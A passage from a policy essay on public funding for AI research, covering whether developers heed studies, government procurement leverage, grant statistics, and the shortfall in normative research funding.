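A developer is free to ignore even a convincing study of its chatbot's effects on claimants. Funders' rules apply only to the people they fund, so they would not bind a company that sells a chatbot without taking a grant. For example, UKRI plans to give its AI projects tools and training for developing AI responsibly, which it will make compulsory "where appropriate", and FAS suggested that NSF could require researchers to follow the federal government's framework for managing AI risks. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to adopt anyone's findings about whom a model should serve.

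The law could require a developer to say within six months whether it accepts a publicly funded finding about its product, and why. Requiring developers to obey research would be a bad idea, because studies conflict and some are wrong. A duty to respond would cost little and make it easier to see which research companies ignore, although a company could give every study the same generic reply.

Governments have a stronger tool when they are the customer. Warso and Baumgartner complain that the EU has not made full use of its purchasing power to support alternatives to big technology companies' products. Governments could use the same power to put research into practice. For example, a welfare department buying a chatbot can require in the contract that the chatbot tell claimants about other benefits they seem to qualify for, and refuse to pay if it doesn't. But the department might not want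 to do this, since it has its own budget to protect.

### Whether the gap is filled

Public money has clearly paid for some research that companies would not have funded. No seller of facial recognition software had much reason to study how a 70% match comes to be treated as certain by the time of a trial, and no developer would have given money to the Migrants' Rights Network to study public voices. The benefits can also take decades to appear. Tom Griffiths, who studies cognition and AI at Princeton, told Riddle that academics should think about technologies that will matter "a few decades in the future", and the artificial neural networks behind today's chatbots grew partly out of publicly funded research on behaviour. In the same report, the sociologist Lori Peek described work on earthquake warnings, a field that SBE has helped to fund. She said scientists could already predict the shaking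 but needed social research to get people to sign up for alerts and know how to respond to them. The users of that research were public agencies and residents, so a test limited to developers would miss this kind of success.

The case against is that a sizeable share of other public AI funding goes to companies themselves. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, counted 19,459 federal AI grants in the United States between 2017 and May 2023. Companies received 23% of them, compared with 6% of grants in all other fields combined. Most of the companies they could trace had 100 employees or fewer, so the grants did not only subsidise large companies. Still, a small company with a grant to build a product is unlikely to study whether the product should exist. Warso and Baumgartner found that private companies were also the largest recipients of Horizon Europe's AI money, and argue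 that the EU starts from a technology and looks for uses, rather than from what people need. Their report argues for public digital infrastructure, so they had a position to defend, but the topics on generative AI and AI agents fit their description.

The research missing from these portfolios is mostly normative. About six of the Systemic Safety Grants have titles on societal questions and one has a title on a normative question. The British government has allocated £23 million for research on AI's economic impact and has announced nothing comparable on what AI should value. The Netherlands is the clearest exception, with €17.9 million for a centre led by philosophers. Normative research gets less funding because a minister who pays for a study of jobs gets numbers that help with a decision, while one who pays for a study of whom the welfare department's chatbot should serve may get an argument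 against the department.

SBE was the main public funder of societal research in the United States, and its near-closure could soon leave the country with little public funding for normative or societal questions about AI. Companies would still publish studies of usage and jobs, but they would choose which data to release.
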